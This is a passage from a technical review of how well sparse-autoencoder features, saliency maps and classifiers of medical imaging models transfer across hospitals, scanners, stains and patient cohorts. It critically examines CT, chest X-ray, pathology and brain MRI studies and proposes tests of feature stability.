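The first three encoders process a scan slice by slice, while COLIPRI-CRM processes it as a volume. DALE-CT-2S was the best slice-based model on CT-RATE. Its score fell by 0.200 on the new collection, and changing only the classifier recovered 0.114 of that, a little over half.

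Damron and colleagues conclude that the poor transfer reflects a misaligned classifier rather than poor features. The recovery supports part of this conclusion. The encoder was identical in both tests, so the information that the new classifier used must already have been in the embeddings. One would expect this if the features were intact but had to be used differently at the new hospital.

Individual features may not have kept their meaning, even if a new classifier trained on the second collection recovers the AUROC. Suppose feature 1 fires on effusions in the first collection, but in the second it fires on thickened pleura, the lining around the lung, and feature 2 fires on effusions. The old classifier fails because it relies on feature 1. A new classifier gives the weight to feature 2 instead, and the AUROC recovers completely. An audit tool that still showed "effusion" for feature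 1 would be wrong on every scan where the feature fires on thickened pleura.

The two collections may also label effusions differently, and a new classifier can learn the new definition from unchanged features. RAD-ChestCT has its own patients and labels, so 0.825 is not a ceiling for scores on it, and the 0.086 that DALE-CT-2S did not regain does not measure damage to the model's features.

A constant scanner offset probably doesn't explain the original fall in AUROC. If a classifier averages the slice embeddings and takes a weighted sum, the offset adds the same amount to every scan's score, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. This may not hold for the classifiers that combined slices in other ways, but a loss of 0.200 suggests that something more complicated changed.

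Damron and colleagues could settle much of this by training an SAE on CT-RATE embeddings and measuring each feature's sensitivity and false-positive rate in both collections. They could also train a sparse classifier on the feature activations in each collection and check whether the two classifiers select the same features.

### Findings that rank correctly but fall below the cut-off

A chest X-ray study found a different pattern: the ranking carried over to other hospitals, but the cut-offs did not. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on NIH films. They tested both on new NIH films and on films from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

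DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, over the eight findings labelled at both sites. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels came from a panel of five radiologists and were more accurate than the NIH labels, which were extracted automatically from reports.

The researchers had used NIH data to set a cut-off score for each finding, above which the network marks it as present. With these cut-offs, DenseNet-121 detected 42 per cent of oedema cases at the NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford. It still separated Stanford films with oedema from those without reasonably well when ranking them by score, with an AUROC of 0.83. Sensitivity fell from 41 to 14 per cent for an enlarged heart but rose for some other findings, so no single adjustment would have corrected all the cut-offs.

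SAE features could have the same problem because training also fixes their cut-off, at the zero point of the ReLU. If an oedema feature behaved like DenseNet-121's oedema score, it would be inactive on almost every oedema case at Stanford and so missing from a list of active features. The ranking of films below the cut-off would also be lost, since they would all have an activation of zero. An auditor would have to look at the inputs to the ReLU to recover it. Neither network in the study had an SAE, so it is unknown whether real SAE features fail this badly, but tests of them should measure sensitivity at the fixed cut-off as well as AUROC.

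### Heatmaps as an error check

The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues mainly tested whether saliency maps, another kind of explanation, could reveal wrong predictions at a new hospital. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Developers often show one beside the result, assuming that a reader will notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

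They scored each heatmap by its enrichment, the share of the heatmap's total strength that falls on the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If 90 per cent of the heatmap's strength falls on a chest region covering 60 per cent of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. If plausible heatmaps accompany correct predictions, enrichment should be higher for true findings than for false alarms.

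They measured this with an AUROC and compared it with the network's own confidence, meaning how far its score was above the cut-off. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

| Test site | Heatmap enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For ViT-B/16, enrichment stayed between 0.522 and 0.536 at all three sites. False alarms usually had heatmaps as plausible as those of correct findings.

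Chapagai and colleagues then built a detector that combined confidence with whether the network gives the same answer when the film is mirrored, and tested whether adding enrichment improved it. They fitted the combination on NIH films. The results rule out an AUROC improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment reduced the AUROC by 0.023.

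The reduction happened because the relation between heatmap concentration and errors reversed in Hanoi. Among NIH predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with concentrated heatmaps were more often right. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi films with local labels, enrichment received a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009 and could have been zero.

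Most of the reversal probably occurred because the network reported a different mix of findings. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to chance at predicting whether a report was correct at both sites. Suppose heatmaps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated, and reports of an enlarged heart are usually wrong at one hospital and usually right at another. Concentration then predicts errors at the first hospital and correct reports at the second, although the heatmaps have not changed. The same could happen to a rule such as "distrust predictions that rely on the device feature", even if the feature's meaning stays the same.

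Averages over findings also hid changes in individual findings. Overall, typical enrichment for DenseNet-121 hardly changed from the NIH to Stanford, but heatmaps became less concentrated for five of the six findings with enough cases to test. A hospital that monitors features should likewise check each one separately.

Unlike a heatmap, a feature with a name such as "chest drain" can reveal that a model looked in the right place for the wrong reason. Chapagai and colleagues show that, for networks like DenseNet-121, the heatmap only rearranges the evidence already in the prediction score. SAE features have a similar weakness because they come from the same embedding as the prediction. If a scanner makes a healthy lung's embedding resemble pneumonia, the classifier and the pneumonia feature can both be wrong, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Researchers could test features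 the same way as heatmaps, by fitting an error detector on feature activations at one hospital and checking whether it detects errors at another better than the model's confidence does.

### Many differences at once

None of these studies can say which difference between hospitals caused a result. The three test sets in the chest X-ray study differ in several ways:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
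| Films taken from front to back | 38% | 84% | None |
| Median age | 48 | 62 | 52 |
| Source of labels | Radiology reports | Panel of 3 or 5 radiologists | Panel of 5 radiologists |
| Films with an enlarged heart | 2% | 31% | 10% |

The Stanford figures for age and view come from the 202 films for which the researchers had this information, and the Hanoi ages come from 468 of the 3,000 films.

Sensitivity for enlarged hearts fell at Stanford, although front-to-back films magnify the heart and should have made enlargement easier to detect. Perhaps the Stanford radiologists labeled milder cases as enlarged, which would be an annotation shift. The patients were also older and many were probably sicker, and the equipment was different. The data fit any of these explanations, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

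Large challenges between hospitals don't help much in judging whether features carry over, because they usually measure only accuracy. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), teams trained models on films from the Spanish collection PadChest, and the organisers tested them on films that included 79 from the NIH, each showing at least one of six rare findings. Results on those 79 films can show that a model misses rare disease at another centre, but not what its features responded to.

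In pathology, each source-site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas stands for one institution and one cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out. A model that recognises the code can therefore predict the cancer type from it. PICASSO's dictionary comes from this collection, so some features that seem specific to a cancer may partly reflect where the slides came from. De Jong and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing centres that had each contributed several cancer types, and the PathoROB researchers also balanced classes across centres.

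Balancing removes differences in how common each class is, but according to Filiot and colleagues, PathoROB's centres also differ in ways that include staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols. Their patients may differ too. If one centre treats more advanced breast cancers than another, an encoder that groups the tumours by centre is partly responding to real biology, yet this lowers its Robustness Index. Researchers need images of the same tissue taken under different conditions to find out how much of the grouping comes from equipment.

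## Experiments on the same tissue scanned under different conditions

A laboratory can scan each glass slide on two scanners. The two sets of images then show the same cells from the same patients with the same stain, so the prevalence and the true labels cannot differ. If a feature fires on a patch in one image but not on the same patch in the other, the difference comes from the scanner, apart from scanning noise and small errors in aligning the images.

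Pairs also show changes that totals hide. Suppose a lymphocyte feature fires on 100 of 1,000 patches from each scanner:

| | Fires on scanner B | Does not fire on scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on scanner A | 70 | 30 |
| Does not fire on scanner A | 30 | 870 |

The feature fired on the same number of patches in both scans, but on 60 patches it fired in only one of the two. Each of those patches either contains lymphocytes or does not, so one of the two results must be wrong, and the researchers know this without labelling any patches. However, comparing paired scans cannot reveal that a feature is misnamed, because a "lymphocyte" feature that really responds to ink on the glass would fire on both scans.

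### Two collections of matched images

Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 stained slides on five scanners and took ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 aligned patches. They computed embeddings with a network trained on everyday photographs. The scanners separated clearly when they plotted how far each patch's embedding was from that of the same patch on one reference scanner, but overlapped heavily when they plotted the embeddings themselves.

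They also trained networks to outline cancer and the tissue around it, and compared the outlines between scanners. The average Dice score over the ten pairs of scanners was 84.9 per cent, and the worst pair scored 75.6. Varying the style of the training images and penalising inconsistent outlines raised these figures to as much as 90.3 and 85.4. But too strong a penalty made the outlines worse, because a network can be consistent by producing the same trivial output for every image. Similarly, a feature that never fires is perfectly stable across scanners, so a stability test should also measure sensitivity.

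The second collection, PLISM, varies the stain as well. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. They placed small samples of 46 human tissues on each slide, stained each of 13 slides differently, and scanned every slide on seven scanners, giving 91 combinations of stain and scanner. They also photographed the slides with six smartphones.

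In PLISM, only the comparisons between scanners use exactly the same tissue. The same slice can't be stained in 13 ways, so each stain is on a neighbouring slice from the same block, which shows the same structures but not quite the same cells. After alignment, matching points on two slices were typically 43 micrometres apart, about a third of the width of a common pathology patch. A lymphocyte feature may therefore activate under one stain and not another because the lymphocyte is not in the second patch. Two of the stains are also deliberately extreme, with about 24 hours in haematoxylin, which would be impractical in a clinic.

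### How far a scanner moves an embedding

Filiot and colleagues took 225 patches of colorectal cancer with one stain from PLISM, computed their embeddings with the tissue encoder H-Optimus-0, and plotted them in two dimensions for each scanner. Between scanners, the cloud of points kept much the same shape and mostly moved as a whole. This is the near-constant offset assumed in the earlier calculation of false positives. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out almost all of the embedding, and a feature's direction may lie mostly outside those two dimensions.

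The offset is only part of the shift, as a direct measurement shows. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) computed SCORPION embeddings with two other tissue encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath. They scaled each of the 384 numbers in an embedding to a standard deviation of 1, so the embeddings of two unrelated patches from the reference scanner would typically be about 28 apart. With Prost40M, the same tissue on a different scanner was 18.7 away on average, about two-thirds as far.

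Subtracting each scanner's average shift reduced this distance to 11.3 for Prost40M, and from 17.6 to 13.8 for DistillPath. It would have fallen almost to zero if each scanner added the same vector to every patch. Scanners therefore shift different patches by different amounts, so a new cut-off for each scanner would repair a feature on some patches but not others.

Part of the remaining shift depends on the slide. Hou and Huang predicted a region's shift slightly better from the other nine regions on its slide than from regions of another slide on the same scanner. The difference was 0.25 to 0.54 on the same scale. Correction was harder for a scanner whose data had not been used to build the method. Using the average shift of the other scanners reduced the distance only to 15.9 for Prost40M and 15.8 for DistillPath, while the method based on nearby regions reduced it to 13.9 and 14.7.

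### Named features on three scanners

Neither of these measurements involved an SAE. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) comes closest to testing named features on rescanned tissue. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on the encoder UNI2-h and used pathologists' outlines to name 69 of them after growth patterns of prostate cancer. They then applied the dictionary, without retraining, to a public collection of 339 biopsies, each scanned on a Leica, a Grundium and a Hamamatsu scanner.

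The dictionary was as sparse on scans from all three scanners as it had been in training, when each small area activated about 48 features on average. But two scans of the same area could each activate about 48 features and share only some of them. On the Leica scans, a network that read all 2,048 features agreed with three pathologists' grades nearly as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. This agreement does not show whether any single named feature activates on the same glands on every scanner. With the three scans aligned, Zafeiriou and colleagues could fill in the two-by-two table above for every named feature.

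The Hamamatsu scanner did stand out when Hou and Huang applied a tissue classifier to 35 slides from the same collection. The classifier found enough benign glands and supporting tissue on 14 of the Leica scans and 12 of the Grundium scans, but on only 3 of the Hamamatsu scans. They had sampled different locations on each scan, which may account for some of the gap. With four times as many locations, the counts were 20 for Leica, 21 for Grundium and 17 for Hamamatsu.

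The choice of layer may matter too. Zafeiriou and colleagues took their embeddings from the 18th of UNI2-h's 24 layers. Filiot and colleagues tested how well embeddings from each layer of H-Optimus-0 could be used to match a SCORPION patch to the same patch from other scanners, and matching became reliable only in the last few layers. If UNI2-h is similar, a dictionary trained on its final layer might be more stable.

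### Fine-tuning the encoder against scanner effects

A developer can also fine-tune the encoder itself. Filiot and colleagues found that Phikon-v2 grouped lymph node patches by medical centre, and the scanner was probably the main reason. Three of the five centres used the same scanner model, and their patches formed a single cluster. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clusters. After fine-tuning, the patches clustered by whether metastasis was present instead of by centre.

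Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders but did not publish how. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a similar method, SPECTRA, in full. Each training step uses patches from 900 locations in PLISM under two combinations of stain and scanner. The encoder has to match each patch from the first combination with the patch from the same location in the second. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder can identify the right one only by its tissue. An encoder that gave every patch the same embedding would fail, which protects against the trivial consistency that Ryu and colleagues saw.

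Both methods raised the PathoROB index, where higher is better:

| Encoder | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA was trained only on PLISM, whose tissue all comes from one hospital in Tokyo. It could not have learned how patients differ between the hospitals in PathoROB, so its gains suggest that scanners and stains cause much of the grouping by hospital. The gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training.

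SPECTRA was also tested on scanners and stains left out of training. Across scanners, the encoders found the matching patch among 256 candidates in 75–98 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and in at least 99 per cent afterwards. Across stains, the figure rose from 56–83 per cent to 88–93 per cent. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so these results don't show how well SPECTRA works on new tissue.

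Fine-tuning lowered scores for classifying patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average. The encoders may have lost a shortcut, since a slide's source in that collection can indicate its cancer type, or they may have lost information about real biology. Training on neighbouring slices could contribute to the second problem by rewarding an encoder for ignoring real differences between them. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

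### An old dictionary on a fine-tuned encoder

If a developer releases a fine-tuned version of an encoder, a hospital's old dictionary will still run without an error because the embeddings have the same length. Neither study tested whether the dictionary's features would still match their labels, however carefully those labels were checked on the original encoder. The good benchmark scores don't show this either, because nearly all of those benchmarks train a new classifier or compare embeddings only with one another.

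In an exaggerated example, tumour starts at (1, 0) and lymphocytes at (0, 1). Fine-tuning rotates the space by 90 degrees, which moves tumour to (0, 1) and lymphocytes to (−1, 0). The distances between patches are unchanged, so a new classifier works as well as before. But the old lymphocyte feature now fires on tumour, and the old tumour feature fires on neither.

The real change is probably smaller, because SPECTRA trains less than 5 per cent as many parameters as the encoder has, and for only 100 to 200 steps. But in the work by Filiot and colleagues, the main direction of variation in Phikon-v2 switched from medical centre to metastasis, which would almost certainly affect a dictionary fitted to the old space.

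The effect of fine-tuning on features is easy to test, because the old and new encoders can process the same image files. Researchers could count the patches on which each feature fires with one encoder but not the other, and any difference would come from fine-tuning alone. Features that had responded to the scanner should stop firing, while those for tumour and lymphocytes should keep firing. If too many of the useful features change, the hospital needs a new dictionary and has to check the labels again.

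Freezing the encoder avoids this problem because the old dictionary still describes the encoder's embeddings correctly. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) introduced ScanGen, an earlier method that trains a small network between a frozen encoder and a classifier for a lung cancer mutation. But the classifier then receives the small network's output instead of the embeddings, so an auditor using the dictionary could see an active scanner feature that the network has already filtered out.

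### Masking the features that identify the scanner

EXPOSE removes features from the dictionary and leaves the encoder unchanged. Witte and colleagues worked with small round samples of prostate tissue, called spots, from patients whose prostate had been surgically removed. They had scanned each of 8,141 spots on an Aperio scanner (setting A) and a 3DHistech scanner (setting B), and aligned the images. They embedded patches of each spot with the encoder H0-mini and trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the embeddings from both settings.

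They then averaged each feature over a spot and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell setting A from setting B. A large positive weight meant that a feature indicated setting B. They ranked the features by this weight and set the top ones to zero. They then trained a second linear classifier on the remaining features, using only data from setting A, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

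To measure the effect on the embeddings themselves, they introduced the Domain Robustness Index (DoRI), which adapts the Robustness Index of de Jong and colleagues. For each spot, it looks at the 20 nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{DoRI} = \frac{\bar{y}-1/n_y}{1/n_y} - \frac{\bar{d}-1/n_d}{1/n_d}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average share of neighbours with the same outcome, $\bar{d}$ is the average share from the same setting, and $n_y$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of possible outcomes and settings. With two possible outcomes and two settings, if 12 of the 20 neighbours share the outcome and 15 share the setting, the index is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A negative value means that the setting has more influence than the outcome.

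The formula treats all outcomes and settings as equally common. If one patient in four relapsed, random neighbours would share the outcome 62.5 per cent of the time, and the first term would be 0.25 for an embedding with no information. A change in the index after masking is therefore easier to interpret than the value itself.

Masking by the probe's weights raised the index steadily, while masking the same number of random features hardly changed it until about 1,000 were gone. The features that the probe picked out do carry information about the setting. The results for relapse prediction are less clear. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

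| Test images | Difference from setting A | Plain embedding | SAE, unmasked | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | None | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
| Setting B | Scanner | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| *Average, settings seen by the SAE* | | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| Second sample | Another part of the prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| Thin slices | 1 micrometre instead of 2.5 | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
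| Thick slices | 10 micrometres instead of 2.5 | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| Long staining | 40 minutes in haematoxylin instead of 4 | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| *Average, unseen settings* | | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

### Where the gain came from

With 3,500 features masked, the average AUROC on the four unseen settings was 0.74 points higher than with the plain embedding. This gain is small compared with the variation between settings, where AUROC with the plain embedding ranged from 58 to 65. The thin, thick and long-stained test sets have only about 290 spots each, so each AUROC is uncertain by several points, although comparing two classifiers on the same spots is more precise.

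The score improved most, by 2.36 points, on the second sample, which had the same scanner, stain and slice thickness as the training images, so most of the gain is unrelated to acquisition. Across the three settings where the slices or the staining changed, the average score rose from 60.1 to 60.3. On thin slices, the score fell from 60.48 to 58.63. The SAE caused that loss, since the score had already dropped to 57.78 before any masking, and masking recovered a little of it.

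All four unseen settings used the same Aperio scanner as setting A, so the only change of scanner was from A to B. The classifier on the plain embedding, trained only on A, had an AUROC of 68.20 on A and 68.58 on B. Because performance did not drop on B, the experiment cannot show that masking repairs a scanner-related loss. The predicted probabilities could still have shifted unnoticed, because AUROC depends only on their ranking. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that Thiringer and colleagues found such shifts on identical slides while the AUROC stayed largely stable.

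Masking 3,500 features leaves 340, or 9 per cent of the dictionary. Witte and colleagues ranked the features from the most positive weight downwards, so the remaining 340 are the ones that point most strongly to setting A and are not neutral between the scanners. A classifier with so few inputs may overfit less, which would also explain the improvement on the second sample.

Masking 3,500 random features and retraining the relapse classifier would test this explanation. Witte and colleagues used random masking as a control for the index but report no such control for relapse prediction. The closest substitute is a comparison on validation images in setting A, where masking 3,500 features from the opposite end of the ranking gave 69.72, compared with 71.44 for the chosen end. So it matters which features remain, but the better set here was the one most typical of the classifier's training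 setting.

A hospital would also have trouble choosing how many features to mask. Masking 256 features worked best on validation images from the two known settings, but on the unseen settings it gave 61.03, slightly worse than the plain embedding. Masking 1,024 was worse still, at 60.20. The advantage of masking 3,500 showed up only in the results for the unseen settings, which a hospital would not have in advance.

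Many of the "scanner" features also respond to tissue. When Witte and colleagues looked at the spots that activated these features most strongly, they often found the same tissue in both settings, although some features also fired on the background. A feature might fire on the same glands in A and B but 30 per cent more strongly in B, which is enough for the probe to tell the settings apart. Masking that feature would remove the information about glands along with the difference between scanners. Dividing its activation by 1.3 in setting B would remove only the difference, and researchers could estimate that factor from the matched spots.

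Information about scanner and disease still appears to be partly separate. The features with the most weight in relapse prediction mostly had small weights in the scanner probe. This suggests that a more selective correction could preserve much of the relapse information.

### Artefacts picked out by a pathologist

In an earlier study, people rather than a probe chose the features to remove. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on patches from two public collections, one of lymph nodes and one of prostate biopsies. Only 74 features fired on the 7.7 million patches, so the researchers could examine all 74 with a pathologist, looking at the ten patches that activated each feature most strongly.

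Five features represented artefacts. In the prostate classifier, ProtoMIL, three of the ten most influential features had no diagnostic meaning and responded to blurred areas or the edge of the tissue. The researchers set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier. For prostate slides, accuracy stayed at 91.6 per cent and the AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. For lymph nodes, accuracy rose from 90.7 to 92.6 per cent and the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.913.

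The classifier could evidently work without the artefacts. Sun and colleagues tested it only on slides from the same two collections, so we don't know whether it became more reliable on another scanner. Masking did help when the data changed in PICASSO's experiment with tissue folds, but the researchers had created that change themselves.

A pathologist can find problems that a scanner probe misses. If both scanners produce blurred patches equally often, a blur feature doesn't help tell them apart, so the probe gives it a low weight even though a classifier may rely on it. A pathologist can also miss problems that the probe finds. If a feature fires on glands with both scanners but more strongly with one, it looks like a good gland feature in its top ten patches. Matched scans would make this second problem visible, because the pathologist could look at patches on which the feature fires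 with one scanner and not with the other.

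## Models trained on different patient groups

Researchers can isolate the effect of equipment by scanning the same slide on two scanners, but they can't change a patient's age or ancestry while keeping everything else the same. Comparisons between patient groups therefore use separate collections of scans, which usually also differ in equipment and disease. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of features between such groups, using brain MRI scans.

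Their models perform segmentation, outlining regions of an image pixel by pixel. Three of their four cohorts have glioma, a tumour that arises from the brain's supporting cells. In these scans, the models outline the tumour's core, the oedema (swelling) around it, and the part that brightens after an injection of contrast agent. In the fourth cohort, which is healthy, the models outline eight anatomical structures.

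The researchers trained a separate SegFormer, a transformer built for segmentation, on each cohort: 1,251 scans of adult glioma, 99 of childhood glioma, 60 of glioma in sub-Saharan African patients and 576 of healthy brains. They then trained one SAE on a middle layer of each model. To match features between two SAEs, they ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using the weights that score each feature and once using the features' directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.8.

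| | Adult glioma | Childhood glioma | African glioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood glioma | 58.9% | | |
| African glioma | 43.2% | 33.9% | |
| Healthy brains | 36.1% | 28.9% | 19.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models share a core of features and that the rest are specific to a population. But they do not report how many features two models trained on the same population would share. Li's SAEs, which differed only in their seeds, had strong matches for 20 to 79 per cent of features at a slightly lower threshold. A match rate of 58.9 per cent could therefore be close to the most that any two training runs would reach.

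### Cohort size and scanners

The African patients are adults too, so age cannot explain why their model shares fewer features with the adult model than the children's model does. Ahmed and colleagues suggest differences in scanners and image quality instead. *EMedNeXt* (2025) does describe the African collection as noisy images from low-field scanners at clinical sites in Nigeria.

The number of training scans explains the figures equally well. Of any two glioma models, the one trained on more scans shares more features with any third model. Overlap with the healthy model, for example, is 36.1 per cent for the adult model, 28.9 per cent for the children's model and 19.2 per cent for the African model. A model trained on 60 scans may have noisier features.

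To test this, researchers could divide the adult cohort into 20 separate groups of 60 scans, train a model on one group, and match its features with those of a model trained on the other adults. If the two models also shared about 43 per cent of their features, differences in patients or scanners would not be needed to explain the African result.

The diseases differ as well. *BraTS-PEDs* (Fathi Kazerooni, Khalili and colleagues, 2024), which describes the childhood collection, reports that adult glioblastoma mostly affects the frontal and temporal lobes, at a median age of 64. Diffuse midline glioma, a common type in that collection, mostly grows in the brainstem of children aged 5 to 10 and often has no clear dead tissue at diagnosis. The healthy model also differs in its task, because it never learned to outline a tumour.

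### Did the models start from the same weights?

Matching by cosine similarity only makes sense here if the four models started from the same weights, because independently trained networks do not share axes. Ahmed and colleagues do not report the starting weights, but their results suggest a common origin, such as a public pretrained SegFormer.

One of the matching methods compared used only the rows of weights. With this method, matched features in the adult and childhood dictionaries were more similar than randomly paired ones by 78.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was 70.1 points even between the adult and healthy models, which had different tasks. Independent networks would be very unlikely to produce gaps this large.

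The cosines are meaningful because the two models have a common origin, but both models might have inherited a shared feature that neither training run altered much. The 58.9 per cent would then measure how little two copies of a model had drifted apart, which is weaker evidence than two models learning the same features separately. If the SAEs also started from the same random numbers, features that never fire could keep their original directions and count as perfect matches. Reporting the shared fraction only for features that fire would rule this out.

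The same comparison suggests that many "specific" features have a fairly close counterpart. With the full method, the gap for shared features was 90.0 points. If the 78.5 points are an average over the whole dictionary, the specific features, which make up the other 41.1 per cent, must average about 62 points. That corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.6. Thasarathan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so they would probably have counted many of these features as matches.

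Some of the reported evidence for the matching method follows from its definition. The method discards every feature for which the weights and the directions do not give the same partner, so it scored 100 per cent on agreement, the share of features for which they do. The Hungarian algorithm never gives two features the same partner, so there were no collisions. The rise from 78.5 to 90.0 also comes largely from keeping only pairs above 0.8.

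### Swapping features between dictionaries

To test whether shared features are interchangeable, Ahmed and colleagues passed the same internal activations through the adult SAE and the childhood SAE. They replaced the adult activations of the shared features with the childhood ones, decoded the result with the adult SAE, and ran the rest of the network. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of features to swap, the new activations are

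$$\tilde z_i = \begin{cases} z_i^{\text{child}} & i\in\mathcal{I}\\ z_i^{\text{adult}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the researchers swapped shared features, the features stayed active in the same parts of the brain and correlated strongly with the originals. Features that were not shared produced diffuse activations or none when swapped. The pattern was the same when the researchers swapped features from the healthy dictionary into the adult one.

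They regard this as causal evidence that shared features are transferable mechanisms. However, both SAEs process the same activations, and the method selects only features whose weights are nearly parallel. If the numbers in an embedding varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between two matched features' scores, before the SAE selects the largest scores, would equal the cosine of their weights, which is at least 0.8. Real embeddings don't fully meet these conditions, but a high correlation is still close to guaranteed.

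The swap also uses only the SAE from the childhood segmentation model, not the model itself. A stronger test would measure how much each swap changes the final outline and whether the matched feature has the same effect inside the childhood model.

### The features that all four models share

Ahmed and colleagues next looked at the features shared by every pair of models. The least similar pair shared 19.2 per cent of a dictionary, so these features can make up no more than that. They mostly represented background, boundaries and normal anatomy. Raising or lowering them in the adult model barely changed its tumour outlines, and doing the same to random features had about as much effect. Raising or lowering adult-specific features changed the outlines strongly in adults and less in children and African patients.

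Common anatomy unsurprisingly reappears most reliably, which fits Peng and colleagues' argument that dictionaries share frequent features. But the healthy cohort also makes this result hard to avoid. A model trained on images without tumours is unlikely to have a tumour feature, so requiring a match in all four models removes most tumour features before steering.

The researchers then treat every feature outside this common set as population-specific, so an oedema feature that reappeared in the adult, childhood and African models would count as specific because the healthy model lacked it. The steering results therefore do not establish their conclusion that failures in new populations come from population-specific features. To show this, they would have to steer features shared by the three glioma models separately from those found only in the adult model. They also do not report the shared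 fraction for each concept, so it is unknown whether oedema features are more or less likely to carry over than tumour core features.

### Suppressing oedema in children

The most striking result is that steering features improved the adult model's outlines of oedema in children. Without steering, the model had a Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, of only 39.4 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues identified the oedema features in the adult SAE and steered them by adding a constant to their activations or by multiplying them. They also tried the reverse, applying the childhood model to adults. Their baseline was a standard filter that removes small isolated regions from the outlines.

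| Dice score (%) | Oedema | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult model on children* | | | |
| No change | 39.4 | 59.6 | 72.5 |
| Small regions removed | 60.0 | 48.6 | 69.1 |
| Constant added | 74.2 | 57.5 | 76.1 |
| Activations multiplied | 52.3 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| *Childhood model on adults* | | | |
| No change | 45.2 | 59.5 | 78.3 |
| Small regions removed | 22.0 | 52.9 | 45.3 |
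| Constant added | 49.3 | 55.0 | 73.3 |
| Activations multiplied | 48.5 | 59.8 | 77.8 |

The adult model marked far too much oedema in children, and only 22.2 per cent of what it marked was correct. When the researchers suppressed the oedema features, precision rose to 73.7 per cent. The childhood model missed oedema in adults, so they amplified the oedema features.

A large gain from suppression may be weak evidence of whether a feature represents oedema correctly. Suppose 30 of 100 images contain oedema and the model predicts some in every image. If its Dice score is 60 on those 30 and 0 on the other 70, its average is 18. If a developer deletes every oedema prediction, the score on the 30 falls to 0. But many evaluations give 100 to an image where both the true and predicted regions are empty, so the other 70 images now score 100 and the average rises to 70, even though the model no longer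 finds any oedema.

Ahmed and colleagues do not state how they score such images or how many of the children's images contain oedema. The simple filter's results give reason to suspect this effect, because oedema Dice rose by more than 20 points while precision rose only from 22.2 to 26.2 per cent. Recall, the share of true oedema that the model finds, would show how much real oedema the suppression removed, but the researchers report it only for the childhood model on adults.

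Even if steering preserved most of the real oedema, it may only have corrected for oedema being less common in children, by making every oedema prediction less likely. A developer could do this without an SAE by subtracting a constant from the model's output score for oedema, but neither of the study's two baselines does so. The second baseline, which filters out uncertain predictions, raised oedema Dice only from 39.4 to 39.6.

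The definition of the regions could also matter. Fathi Kazerooni and colleagues explain that the childhood labels combine non-enhancing tumour, cysts and dead tissue into one core region. The adult model may outline some of the non-enhancing tumour as oedema, which the childhood labels would count as wrong. But if that were the main problem and suppression moved those pixels into the core, the core's score should have risen, and it fell from 59.6 to 57.5. The model may instead be mistaking swelling around the brain's fluid-filled ventricles for oedema around the tumour, which *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (Fathi Kazerooni, Khalili and colleagues, 2023) lists as a common error in automated outlines of childhood tumours.

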